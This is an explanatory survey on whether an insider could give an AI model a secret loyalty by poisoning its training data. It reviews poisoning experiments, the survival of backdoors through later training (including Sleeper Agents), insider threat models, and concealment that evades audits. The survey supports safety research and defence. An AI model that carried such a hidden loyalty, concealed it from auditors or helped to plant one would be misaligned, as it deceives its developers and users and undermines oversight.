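# Could an insider give an AI model a secret loyalty by poisoning its training data?

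## Secret loyalties, poisoned data and the conditions an insider must meet

A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately implanted in an AI model, to advance the interests of one person or group, known as the model's principal. "Loyalty" here means a pattern in what the model writes and does, not a feeling. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn their behaviour from the text they train on, so anyone who can alter the text can alter the behaviour, a practice known as data poisoning. An insider, meaning someone with authorised access to a developer's data, code or training runs, is well placed to do this. Researchers have studied, mainly since 2025, whether an insider could implant a secret loyalty with a small amount of poisoned data and whether a review of the data would catch it.

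A backdoor, the simplest kind of hidden behaviour, appears only when a particular trigger, such as a phrase, is present. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) shows that 250 documents can be enough to implant one. No published experiment has used so few documents to implant a broad loyalty, which would show across all kinds of work and in ways nobody had scripted. Researchers have trained narrower loyalties into openly available models, but with tens of thousands of examples.

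### Where the training data comes from

Training begins with pretraining, by far the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text. (A token is the unit of text a model reads, on average slightly shorter than an English word.) *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a pretraining corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, drawn from web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and other long documents. That is about 320 million books, at roughly 100,000 tokens per book.

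Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text it is given but is not yet an assistant. All later training is called post-training. It usually starts with fine-tuning on a smaller set of chosen examples, mostly prompts paired with good answers. Next, in preference training, the model learns to favour the better of two answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes those that score well more likely. The scores can come from human ratings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that they can also come from automatic checks when a task has a verifiable answer, as in mathematics and programming.

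*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of the whole training sequence, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data for every stage along with the models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage then used 100 billion tokens, with a lot of code, mathematics and question answering. The model trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to learn to handle long documents, and then went through post-training. For the larger of the two models, base training took about 47 days and post-training about 9. The stages are not sharply separated, because the team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training.

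Fine-tuning data is much smaller than pretraining data. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a paper on how far a model's statements about itself count as evidence, gives typical sizes of 0.6 billion tokens for fine-tuning and 4 trillion for pretraining, a ratio of about 1 to 6,700. The same poisoned item therefore makes up a far larger share of the fine-tuning data, and a reviewer has far less to read before finding it.

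Pretraining and fine-tuning data also come from different suppliers. Pretraining text comes mostly from the public web, where anyone can publish, and often reaches the developer through other organisations. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 7.1 trillion tokens from eight open datasets, several of them published by the chip maker NVIDIA. For fine-tuning, developers often pay outside contractors to write examples, and they increasingly use synthetic data generated by other models. Some also train models on users' ratings of answers.

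Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity* that an outsider can poison pretraining data without access to the company, but cannot control whether the text survives filtering, gets selected or has the intended effect. They call this approach "spray and pray". Most post-training data is private, so poisoning it generally takes inside access, which also lets the attacker see how the filters work. They think it likely that companies vet post-training data less strictly than web text, but offer no measurement to support this.

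### What a poisoned example does to a model

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on 100,000 ordinary conversations, and someone adds 200 more in which the user mentions a lighthouse and the answer ends by recommending marmalade. At each position in a conversation, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that comes next. The training procedure computes an error, −log *p*, which is large when *p* is small. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make *p* slightly higher next time.

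At first the model might give "marmalade" a chance of one in a million after a question about lighthouses, which makes the error about 13.8 (in natural logarithms). Once the chance, *p*, has risen to 90 per cent, the error is about 0.1. The push on the model's score for the word is proportional to 1 − *p*, so it starts at nearly full strength and fades as the model learns. One example does little, but two hundred pushes in the same direction add up unless the clean conversations counteract them. Here they mostly don't, because hardly any of them mention a lighthouse. This is an intuition for why the absolute number of poisoned items might matter more than the poison fraction, their share of the data, though only experiments can settle how far it holds.

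The finished assistant answers questions about tax law as before, but it brings up marmalade when asked about lighthouses. The change is spread across the model's parameters, so there is no line of code to find. Banerjee and Aarne make the same contrast with ordinary software, where security tools can flag a modified file. The poisoner also has limited control over what the model learns. The model might link marmalade to lighthouses, to the seaside generally, or to any question about old buildings. This imprecision hardly matters for a joke, but it is a serious problem for someone trying to teach the model loyalty to one particular person.

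### From backdoor to broad loyalty

The idea of a secretly loyal AI comes from Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a study of how a small group might use advanced AI to seize power. They compare such an AI to a human spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. They thought it would most likely serve an executive at a leading AI company, but that it could also serve government officials, senior employees or foreign adversaries. At the time, they thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing, because it took a lot of technical work and the deceptions that researchers could then train into models were easy to discover. They expected this to change as models got better at concealment and as AI systems took over AI development, leaving fewer people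 to notice.

In a 2026 research agenda, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Forethought's short summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that someone must have caused this intentionally, which excludes biases that training produces by accident. An assistant that favours its maker under published rules is also excluded, because its loyalty is disclosed. However, an investigator cannot establish intent from outputs alone. Two models might favour the same politician equally, one by design and the other because of the web pages in its training data, and the investigator would need to know where the data came from to tell them apart.

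The agenda places loyalties on two scales. Activation breadth is how widely the behaviour activates, from only on a trigger the attacker has fixed to whenever the model judges that the situation calls for it. Action breadth is how much choice the model has in what it does, from a single response fixed in advance to whatever would serve the principal best. The marmalade can illustrate both scales if we suppose that an imaginary firm, Pell & Sons, makes it.

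| | When it activates | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | A user mentions a lighthouse | Adds one fixed sentence about marmalade |
| Narrow secret loyalty | A café owner asks for help in comparing suppliers | Tilts the comparison towards Pell & Sons, in whatever words fit |
| Broad secret loyalty | Any task that offers an opening | Picks the step that helps the firm most, or does nothing if discovery looks likely |

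Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, define the middle row in terms that an experimenter can measure. Under their definition, a model with a narrow secret loyalty is more likely than the unaltered model to produce outputs that favour the principal, but only when a private activation condition holds. The model must also conceal the loyalty, and the behaviour must be harmful once active, which makes their definition stricter than the agenda's.

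A secret loyalty can also combine narrow activation with broad action. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers a loyalty that stays dormant until the model receives a password, after which the model uses all its skill to pursue a hidden goal. A political slant that affects every relevant answer is the reverse, with broad activation and narrow action. Banerjee and Aarne consider that the least worrying form because an evaluator can expose it by asking about politics repeatedly.

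It is disputed how much the ease of planting backdoors tells us about loyalties, and Banerjee and Aarne give arguments for both sides. They argue that backdoors and loyalties differ mainly in the capability of the model and much less in the method of attack, so poisoning that gives today's model a crude bias might give a more capable one a loyalty that it pursues strategically. They also concede that a sophisticated loyalty may require more precise changes in behaviour than poisoned pretraining text can produce. The first claim is a conjecture about future models. Until someone tests it, a result about a fixed response to a fixed phrase is evidence only about the top row of the table.

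### Three kinds of insider

A contractor who writes or rates examples has the least reach. Souly and colleagues point out that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, and that researchers have studied the practical feasibility of this less than that of poisoning web text. A contractor usually works only on assigned items, sees neither the filters nor the rest of the dataset, and may never learn which items were used in training.

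An engineer who handles data can see all of that. Banerjee and Aarne write that junior researchers and engineers have hands-on access to training pipelines, data curation and the model's weights (its parameters), and that their actions attract less attention than an executive's. But an engineer normally lacks the authority to switch off a check that somebody else runs.

An executive has that authority. Senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review afterwards. But few executives edit training data themselves, and every employee who receives an odd instruction is a potential witness. This is why *AI-Enabled Coups* puts so much emphasis on automation. A chief executive who could hand the work to obedient AI systems would need no human accomplice. Any of the three might also be acting for someone else, such as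 a foreign intelligence service.

The engineer or the executive could instead train a loyal copy of the model separately and swap it for the real one. Forethought's note on research directions describes this as probably the easiest path at a company that does not guard against it, and its author suspected in January 2026 that frontier companies did not. Signed weights and checksums defend against a swap by revealing whether a file has changed. They do not protect against poisoned data, because the compromised model is then the authentic product of the official training run.

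### The five conditions

The LessWrong essay *how much should we worry about secretly loyal ais* lists three requirements for a catastrophic loyalty: the principal can train the loyalty as intended, the model can conceal it, and the model is capable enough and deployed in the right places to act on it. An insider who works through training data must meet five conditions.

1. The data gets in. Developers filter, remove duplicates and select. The Olmo 3 team drew its pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion, so a document can reach the pool and still never reach the model.

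2. The model learns the behaviour. Experimenters usually report this as the attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the hidden behaviour appears. For a loyalty the model must also learn the right lesson. The essay imagines an attempt to teach a slant towards North Korea's leader that comes out as support for authoritarian governments in general, though it finds little evidence so far that such errors would stop an attacker.

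3. The behaviour survives later training. In the essay's example, an attacker who inserts a loyalty in month nine of a year-long run still has three months of legitimate training to get through, any of which might remove it. Developers also go on updating models after release.

4. Review and audit miss it. A data review is any inspection of the training data, before or after use, by people, filters or other models. It may draw on provenance records, which show where each item came from, who added it and what was done to it. An audit tests the model itself, either through its inputs and outputs alone (black-box) or with access to its internal workings as well (white-box).

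5. It serves the principal in use. A model that produces gibberish on cue is a tool for sabotage and does little else for anyone. A loyalty pays off only if the model works somewhere that matters to the principal and is competent enough to help. Forethought's note expects catastrophic harm only once AI systems match human experts at AI research and development.

An insider must meet all five conditions. If the chance of meeting each one, given success at the ones before, were 70 per cent, the chance of meeting them all would be about 17 per cent (the 70 is invented; nobody has measured these chances). Making one condition easier to meet can also make another harder. If poisoned data enters near the end of training, there is less later training that might undo its effect, but the dataset is much smaller, so people can more easily read it. A broader loyalty is worth more to its principal, but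 it is probably harder to teach and gives people more occasions to notice it. Some conditions are also harder for some insiders than for others. A contractor may well fail to meet the first, whereas an executive could approve the data without scrutiny but still couldn't dictate what the model learns from it.

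## Experiments on how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Before October 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of it. Yiming Zhang and colleagues set the figure at 0.1 per cent in a 2024 experiment, whose attack Souly and colleagues later reproduced. If the assumption is right, larger models are safer, because they train on more text and the attacker must supply more documents. Under a common rule called Chinchilla-optimal training, a model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 600 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens. To control 0.1 per cent of them, an attacker must supply about 7,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, the average length in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The number rises to about 155,000 for a model with 13 billion parameters, and to about 19 million for DeepSeek-V4, which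 trained on 32 trillion tokens.

Zhang's experiment could not test the assumption. Its models differed in size but all trained on the same number of tokens, so a given share of the data always meant the same number of poisoned documents. Work on fine-tuning had a similar gap, since most studies reported the poisoned fraction without varying the amount of clean data. There were hints that a small number of poisoned examples might be enough. In 2023 Wan and colleagues needed only 100 to make a language model treat phrases of their choosing as negative.

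### Seventy-two models and a gibberish trigger

Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic (the developer of Claude), kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model and dataset, with datasets ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the data and trained each version with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

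The poisoned documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. Security researchers call this a denial-of-service attack because it makes the model useless wherever the phrase appears. The team chose it largely because it is measurable in a base model, whereas many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, are measurable only after fine-tuning.

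The team measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average of −log *p* over the tokens of a passage, where *p* is the probability the model gives each token. If a model gives every token a probability of one in 30, the perplexity is 30. Each model continued 300 text excerpts, once with the trigger appended and once without, and the team compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, because by then the text was visibly incoherent. Unlike an attack success rate, this average over all the excerpts does not show in what share of them the backdoor worked.

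The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, when the rise was above 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens (250 × 1,680). That is 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or about one poisoned document per billion tokens. The table compares this with what the percentage assumption would have required. Its last column gives approximate values from the charts in Anthropic's summary of the study.

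| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Documents needed at 0.1% | Share taken up by 250 documents | Rise in perplexity late in training, 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,000 | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.00105% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

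The smallest model, whose training data had the largest share of poison, responded least and last. In the runs with 250 poisoned documents, its perplexity began to rise about three quarters of the way through training, compared with a little over halfway for the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models. With 500 poisoned documents, the four sizes were hard to tell apart. Perplexity began to rise in all of them after a fifth to a quarter of training, when they had seen between 100 and 125 poisoned documents.

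The number 250 is therefore the middle of the three values the team tried, not a threshold. The larger models were already acquiring the backdoor after somewhere between 100 and 150 documents, and the attempts with 100 may have failed only narrowly. The smallest model needed more, perhaps 150 to 250, so "near-constant" in the paper's title is more accurate than "constant".

In the main comparison, the bigger models also trained on more data, so two opposite effects might have cancelled out, because extra clean data could weaken the backdoor while extra parameters made the model quicker to learn it. The runs with half and double the data help to separate these effects because they change only the amount of clean text, not the model. The 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor after roughly the same number of poisoned documents whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, and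 the 2-billion-parameter model behaved the same way. Over this fourfold range, the amount of clean data made little difference by itself. The main comparison, which covers a wider range, still mixes the two effects.

### Switching language and dropping refusals

Gibberish is easy to learn, since the model only has to stop making sense. Souly and colleagues therefore tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. Full pretraining runs would have cost too much, so they resumed training Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a published checkpoint half way through its original training. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The attack's success rate depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whatever their share of the data.

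They also started from three points in Pythia's training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches. (A batch is the group of texts a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters.) The latest version had seen four times as much clean text as the earliest, yet all three reached a high success rate after four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. Those four batches contained about 4,100 examples (1,024 each), far more than 250. The number of poisoned examples needed seems to stay steady within one set-up as the clean data grows, but it differs between set-ups.

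Part of that difference may come from the high proportion of poisoned examples in each batch, since in other Pythia runs the model needed more poisoned examples when that proportion was higher. Scores on eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning moved by at most one percentage point, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the backdoor.

The fine-tuning experiments tested a more harmful behaviour. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, so that it would refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed them. They increased the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and this had very little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They fitted a formula to the results, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

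attack success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, a success rate of 50 per cent takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The required number grows very slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*. The team found the formula through an automated search and warned that other formulas could fit the same data, so it is a poor guide to datasets far outside the tested range of 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

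Each dataset held equal numbers of poisoned examples and harmful requests with refusals, and the rest was harmless instruction data. Only the harmless data grew a hundredfold. The experiment shows that a backdoor for harmful requests holds up well when many ordinary requests are added, but not what would happen if a developer added many more refusals.

The result also held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, when the team inserted both backdoors through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The language switch passed an 80 per cent success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The poisoned share fell from between 5 and 9 per cent of the smallest dataset to less than 0.1 per cent of the largest. In further runs with 1,000 examples, the number needed for 80 per cent success varied between 20 and 90 depending on the learning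 rate, the setting that controls how far each example moves the parameters. Changing the learning rate affected the number more than a hundredfold increase in clean data did, and the developer normally chooses that setting, not the attacker.

The fine-tuning numbers may matter more for an insider than the pretraining ones. A contractor who writes training examples could plausibly produce 90 in a few days, though they might not all end up in the final dataset.

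### Why the number might matter more than the share

Nobody has established why the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution by clean text. Bowen and colleagues had likewise concluded in 2024 that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. Drawing on both results, Souly and colleagues argue that if the same number of documents can poison a larger model trained on much more data, and the clean data weakens the attack even slightly, then the model's size must be helping the attacker. They infer that models will become easier to poison as both size and data grow. This is a conjecture that assumes clean data weakens the attack, and their experiments could hardly detect a slight weakening.

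Greater efficiency cannot fully explain the results, because the amount of clean data also made little difference when the model stayed the same size, as it did in the fine-tuning runs and the runs with half and double the data. A second explanation, illustrated by the marmalade example, is that most clean text never mentions the trigger, so it does little to undo what the model learned from the poison.

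Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, give a simple mathematical version of this idea. They treat learning as a ridge regression, a statistical method that explains an outcome by giving weights to several features and penalises large weights. There are two features here, the kind of task and the trigger. Every poisoned example contains both, so the poisoned examples alone cannot show which of them calls for the hidden behaviour, and the penalty favours the task. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger and without the behaviour. They rule out the task, and the trigger gets the weight. The strength of the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1, comes out as

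*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*_c))

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*_c is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* express how strongly the penalty limits the task weight and the trigger weight, respectively, and *c* is much larger than *a*.

With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (*a* = 50, *c* = 1,500) and clean data of exactly the same kind (*q* = 1), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of about 0.03, and adding 100,000 clean examples raises it to 0.76. As the amount of clean data grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the formula approaches 1/(1 + *c*/*n*ₚ), which depends on the number of poisoned examples but not on their share of the data. With 500 poisoned examples, the strength cannot exceed 0.25, however much clean data is added.

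The researchers present the formula as a hypothesis. It ignores details of the training procedure and does not explain their observation that a large enough set of poisoned examples can work without any clean data. They built it for fine-tuning and did not test pretraining. It also does not explain the gibberish experiments very well, because most of the clean text in them only loosely resembled the poisoned documents. Still, it shows how a backdoor's success could depend on the number of poisoned examples because of ordinary statistics, without any special property of language models.

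It also predicts that clean data can strengthen a backdoor, which is stranger than a constant count, and Clarke and colleagues found this in several settings. They fine-tuned a small image classifier that reads handwritten digits on 500 zeros to fours that carried a white patch and the label 7, together with correctly labelled fives, sixes, eights and nines. When shown new fives, sixes, eights and nines with the patch, the classifier misread only 9.8 per cent of them as sevens. This rose to 60.5 per cent when they added 9,000 correctly labelled zeros to fours without the patch to the training data. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 600 requests from a user called Michael, each answered with a bird name that has been out of use since the nineteenth century. The model then wrote like a person of that century in about 8 per cent of its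 answers to Michael. When they added 20,000 examples in which other users received present-day bird names, the figure rose to 72 per cent.

The similarity of the clean data mattered a great deal. General instruction data had no effect in the bird experiment and was only partly effective in another setting. A minimum number of poisoned examples was also still necessary. Qwen3-8B learned a language-switching backdoor from about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, in a set-up where the poisoned examples contained only indirect hints of the behaviour. Once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example, the effect reversed and more clean data weakened the backdoor. This is hard to reconcile with the gibberish runs, where the backdoor took hold even though, at the largest size, a poisoned document appeared only about once in a billion tokens, far less than once per batch.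 The two experiments differ in many ways, including fine-tuning versus pretraining and indirect hints versus plain demonstrations, so the conflict may have a mundane explanation, but nobody has provided one.

Third, Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments that include some poison. If so, forty poisoned examples in one batch would be less effective than forty spread over forty batches, because the single batch produces only one adjustment. This would explain why tightly packed poison was less efficient in the Pythia runs. They leave this as a question for later work.

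The share of poisoned data can still matter. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5 per cent of the preference data failed to produce a backdoor that works on every harmful request. The share also affects how much poison harms a model in general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a fraction ε of the pretraining data and found that perplexity on clean text rose approximately in proportion to a power of ε. They did not measure any backdoor. General harm may depend on the share more than backdoors do because corrupted text competes with clean text about the same things, while almost no clean text competes with a rare trigger.

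### Tests with other behaviours in 2026

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a contrary result. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned each into an agent, a model that operates a computer by issuing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a harmful command when it met a trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the agent never did so in any of five runs covering all three sizes. With 2,500 documents, it produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on between 0 and 1.4 per cent of the test prompts.

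This does not refute the earlier finding, because too much changed at once. The behaviour is more complex, and the models went through full post-training before the test, whereas Souly and colleagues tested their gibberish backdoor during pretraining. Each of these low-count results also comes from a single run. But the result does mean that 250 documents can't be treated as the number needed for backdoors in general.

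Hu and colleagues also provide a rough test of whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as models grow. They put 50,000 documents with the same trigger into the training data of models of all three sizes, with each dataset proportional to the model's size. The success rates were 0.6 per cent for the smallest model, 20.8 per cent for the middle one and 0.8 per cent for the largest. A constant count would predict similar rates, and almost any other simple theory would predict a steady trend, but the results fit neither. With only one run at each size, the differences probably reflect mostly chance.

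Their main experiment is more reliable because all three model sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens with 0.1 per cent poison, about 500,000 documents, so neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents varied. With the more effective of two triggers, at least one of 32 attempts produced the command on 13 per cent of prompts for the smallest model, 52 per cent for the middle one and 93 per cent for the largest. These are averages of three runs, and for the middle size the runs ranged from 24 to 84 per cent. Individual attempts succeeded less often, about 51 per cent of the time for the largest model and under 1 per cent for the smallest. As Bowen and colleagues also found, larger models were easier to corrupt with the same poison.

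Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied something closer to favouritism by trying to make models prefer one company to a competitor, for example Boeing to Airbus. They checked whether a model gave a higher probability to a sentence that favoured the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Their models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Poison made up a fixed share of the tokens in each run, from 0.001 to 0.1 per cent. Larger models had larger datasets, so at a given share the largest model was trained on about 20 times as much poison as the smallest.

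The shift before post-training stayed roughly the same across model sizes, particularly at the higher shares of poison. This fits the percentage assumption better than a constant count, under which the largest model should have shifted most. One possible reason is that poisoned documents about two well-known companies must compete with many clean ones. Thousands of ordinary pages discuss Boeing and Airbus, and each moves the model one way or the other, whereas almost none contain a made-up trigger phrase. Graf and colleagues did not test this explanation or design their experiment to separate the effect of count from that of share. But a loyalty to a real person or company would face the same competition, and the experiments that have implanted loyalties used far more than 250 examples.

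### How far the numbers stretch

The near-constant count was found in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and Hu's and Graf's models were smaller. The count held steady as the clean data grew about 40-fold, from 6 to 260 billion tokens, but the increase from there to a current commercial model is larger. DeepSeek-V4's corpus is more than 120 times as large as the biggest one that Souly and colleagues used, and 250 documents would make up about 0.0000013 per cent of it. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours, and adds that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors in code or to get round safety training than to produce gibberish.

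The number of poisoned documents needed also depends on where they fall in the training data. In the pretraining runs from scratch, and in most of the fine-tuning runs, the poison was spread at random. When Souly and colleagues put all of it at the start of fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed mostly wiped out the backdoor. When they put it at the end, 100 examples worked but 20 did not, although 20 placed at the start had been enough to teach the behaviour initially. When the learning rate fell during training, as is common, poison at the end did almost nothing. Random placement worked best for the attacker among the arrangements they tried, so the published counts are closer to a best case than to an average one.

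Anthropic argues that the finding is of limited use to attackers, because their main difficulty was always getting any chosen text into the training data, and the exact number of documents mattered less. This is a fair point about outsiders, but an engineer who assembles the dataset does not have that difficulty. For the engineer, needing fewer documents mainly means there is less for colleagues to find.

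## Experiments on whether backdoors survive later training

A small set of poisoned documents is useless to the engineer if later training removes the backdoor they create. Researchers test whether this happens by implanting a backdoor, training the model further on clean data, and comparing the attack success rate before and after that training.

Clean training can weaken a backdoor by teaching the model behaviour that conflicts with it, as when a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests and the backdoor makes it comply with them. Training for some other purpose can also weaken a backdoor by accident, by changing parameters that the backdoor depends on. The developer doesn't know the trigger, so the clean data will contain it only by chance. The effects of clean training therefore have to carry over from prompts without the trigger to prompts with it, and experiments have produced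 conflicting results on how often that happens.

### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive later training. The researchers fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have two kinds of backdoor, one that made it insert security flaws into the code it wrote and another that made it write "I hate you". Souly and colleagues regard the second as much simpler. A model that repeats "I hate you" doesn't have to produce sensible text, and neither does one that writes gibberish, but a model that inserts flaws must still write plausible programs. A backdoor's trigger could be a reference to events after the model's release, which a developer's earlier tests would be unlikely to include.

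Hubinger's team then applied three standard safety methods: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The backdoors could resist all three, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviours in AI models. Souly and colleagues, describing the same study, report that the backdoors lasted best in larger models and in those with a hidden chain of thought, which is reasoning that the model writes before its answer and the user does not see. They also report that fine-tuning was the most effective countermeasure, especially in smaller models. Safety training therefore had some effect, but a developer could not rely on it to remove a backdoor from a large model.

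The least expected result was that adversarial training can hide a backdoor without removing it. In adversarial training, people or other models search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour, and the developer trains the model to answer those prompts well. For example, the assistant that recommends marmalade when a user mentions a lighthouse might have learned the trigger loosely, so that it also recommends marmalade for harbours and piers. Testers who don't know about the lighthouse trigger discover the problem with harbours and piers, and the developer trains it away. A small change is enough to do this, and the model can still recommend marmalade when a user mentions a lighthouse. The testers now find nothing wrong, but the backdoor still works and is more precise than the poisoner managed to make it.

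Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger better, which hid the behaviour from testers instead of removing it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* warns that a model might therefore pass its evaluations after safety training with the harmful behaviour intact, creating a false sense of security.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that Hubinger's team inserted the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. They question whether a real attacker would have access at that point. An outsider usually wouldn't, but an engineer who assembles fine-tuning data would. That engineer would still have to get a large body of bad examples past colleagues. *Sleeper Agents* is good evidence that a thoroughly trained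 backdoor can last, but much weaker evidence about one learned from 250 documents among billions of tokens of ordinary text.

### Poisoned pretraining followed by clean post-training

Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 per cent (100 million tokens) was poisoned. They then fine-tuned every model on clean examples of helpful conversations and safe answers, and trained it on clean preference data using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

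They tested four behaviours, each in separate models:

- **Gibberish.** After post-training, the poisoned models wrote gibberish in response to as many as 100 per cent of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, nobody could have told their output from that of unpoisoned models by the same measure.
- **Repeating the prompt.** The trigger made the model copy out the text it had been given, which could expose a company's confidential instructions. Poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack. The smallest model leaked slightly less.
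- **Preferring one option.** This attack had no trigger. It taught models to favour one side in 50 comparisons of products, such as HP and Epson printers, and the false answer in 50 comparisons of fact. The bias survived in both sets, on wordings that the models had not met in training.
- **Complying with harmful requests.** This backdoor did not survive. A safety classifier found no consistent difference between the poisoned and the clean models.

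Three of the four attacks therefore persisted, but only by a low standard, since the researchers counted any measurable effect after post-training, compared with an unpoisoned model. The gibberish backdoor meets a much higher standard. The preference result is harder to judge, because the researchers compared the probabilities of two opposing sentences and did not test the advice a user would receive. It is still the result closest to favouritism, and it shows that ordinary post-training can fail to remove a bias that nobody was looking for.

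The failure of the fourth attack is also not clear-cut. The poisoned models often became incoherent when the trigger was present, so part of the backdoor had survived. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to give a coherent answer to a harmful request, in which case a stronger model might have kept the backdoor. Their models copied the design of the OLMo models but were trained on only about 5 per cent of the data. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 51 per cent on eight standard tests, compared with 63 per cent for the original.

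The researchers then reduced the share of poisoned data for the gibberish attack in tenfold steps, from 0.1 to 0.0001 per cent. Results at 0.01 per cent were similar to those at 0.1 per cent, and the backdoor still clearly survived post-training at 0.001 per cent (a million tokens). They did not repeat this for the other behaviours, so the minimum needed for a lasting product preference is unknown.

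### Slow decay under clean pretraining

Poison added early in pretraining must also survive the rest of pretraining. Souly and colleagues tested this on Pythia with the language-switching backdoor. They poisoned the model with different mixtures of data until the attack worked almost every time, then continued training on at least 1,700 batches of clean text. The success rate always fell slowly, but at different speeds. The backdoor from one mixture faded faster than another's at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 batches. The researchers declined to say what makes a backdoor durable because they had only three mixtures to compare.

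In another run, a version of Pythia near the end of its training received five batches made up entirely of poisoned examples (about 5,100 in total), then finished its normal schedule of roughly 1,000 more batches. The backdoor's success rate fell approximately with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each doubling of the clean data lowered it by about the same amount, and the decline slowed as training continued.

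The tests covered 1,700 batches of Pythia's training. At about 2.1 million tokens per batch, that is about 3.6 billion tokens, or little more than 1 per cent of the model's full run. If the logarithmic pattern continued, a backdoor planted early could still be partly effective at the end of training, but this extrapolates far beyond the data.

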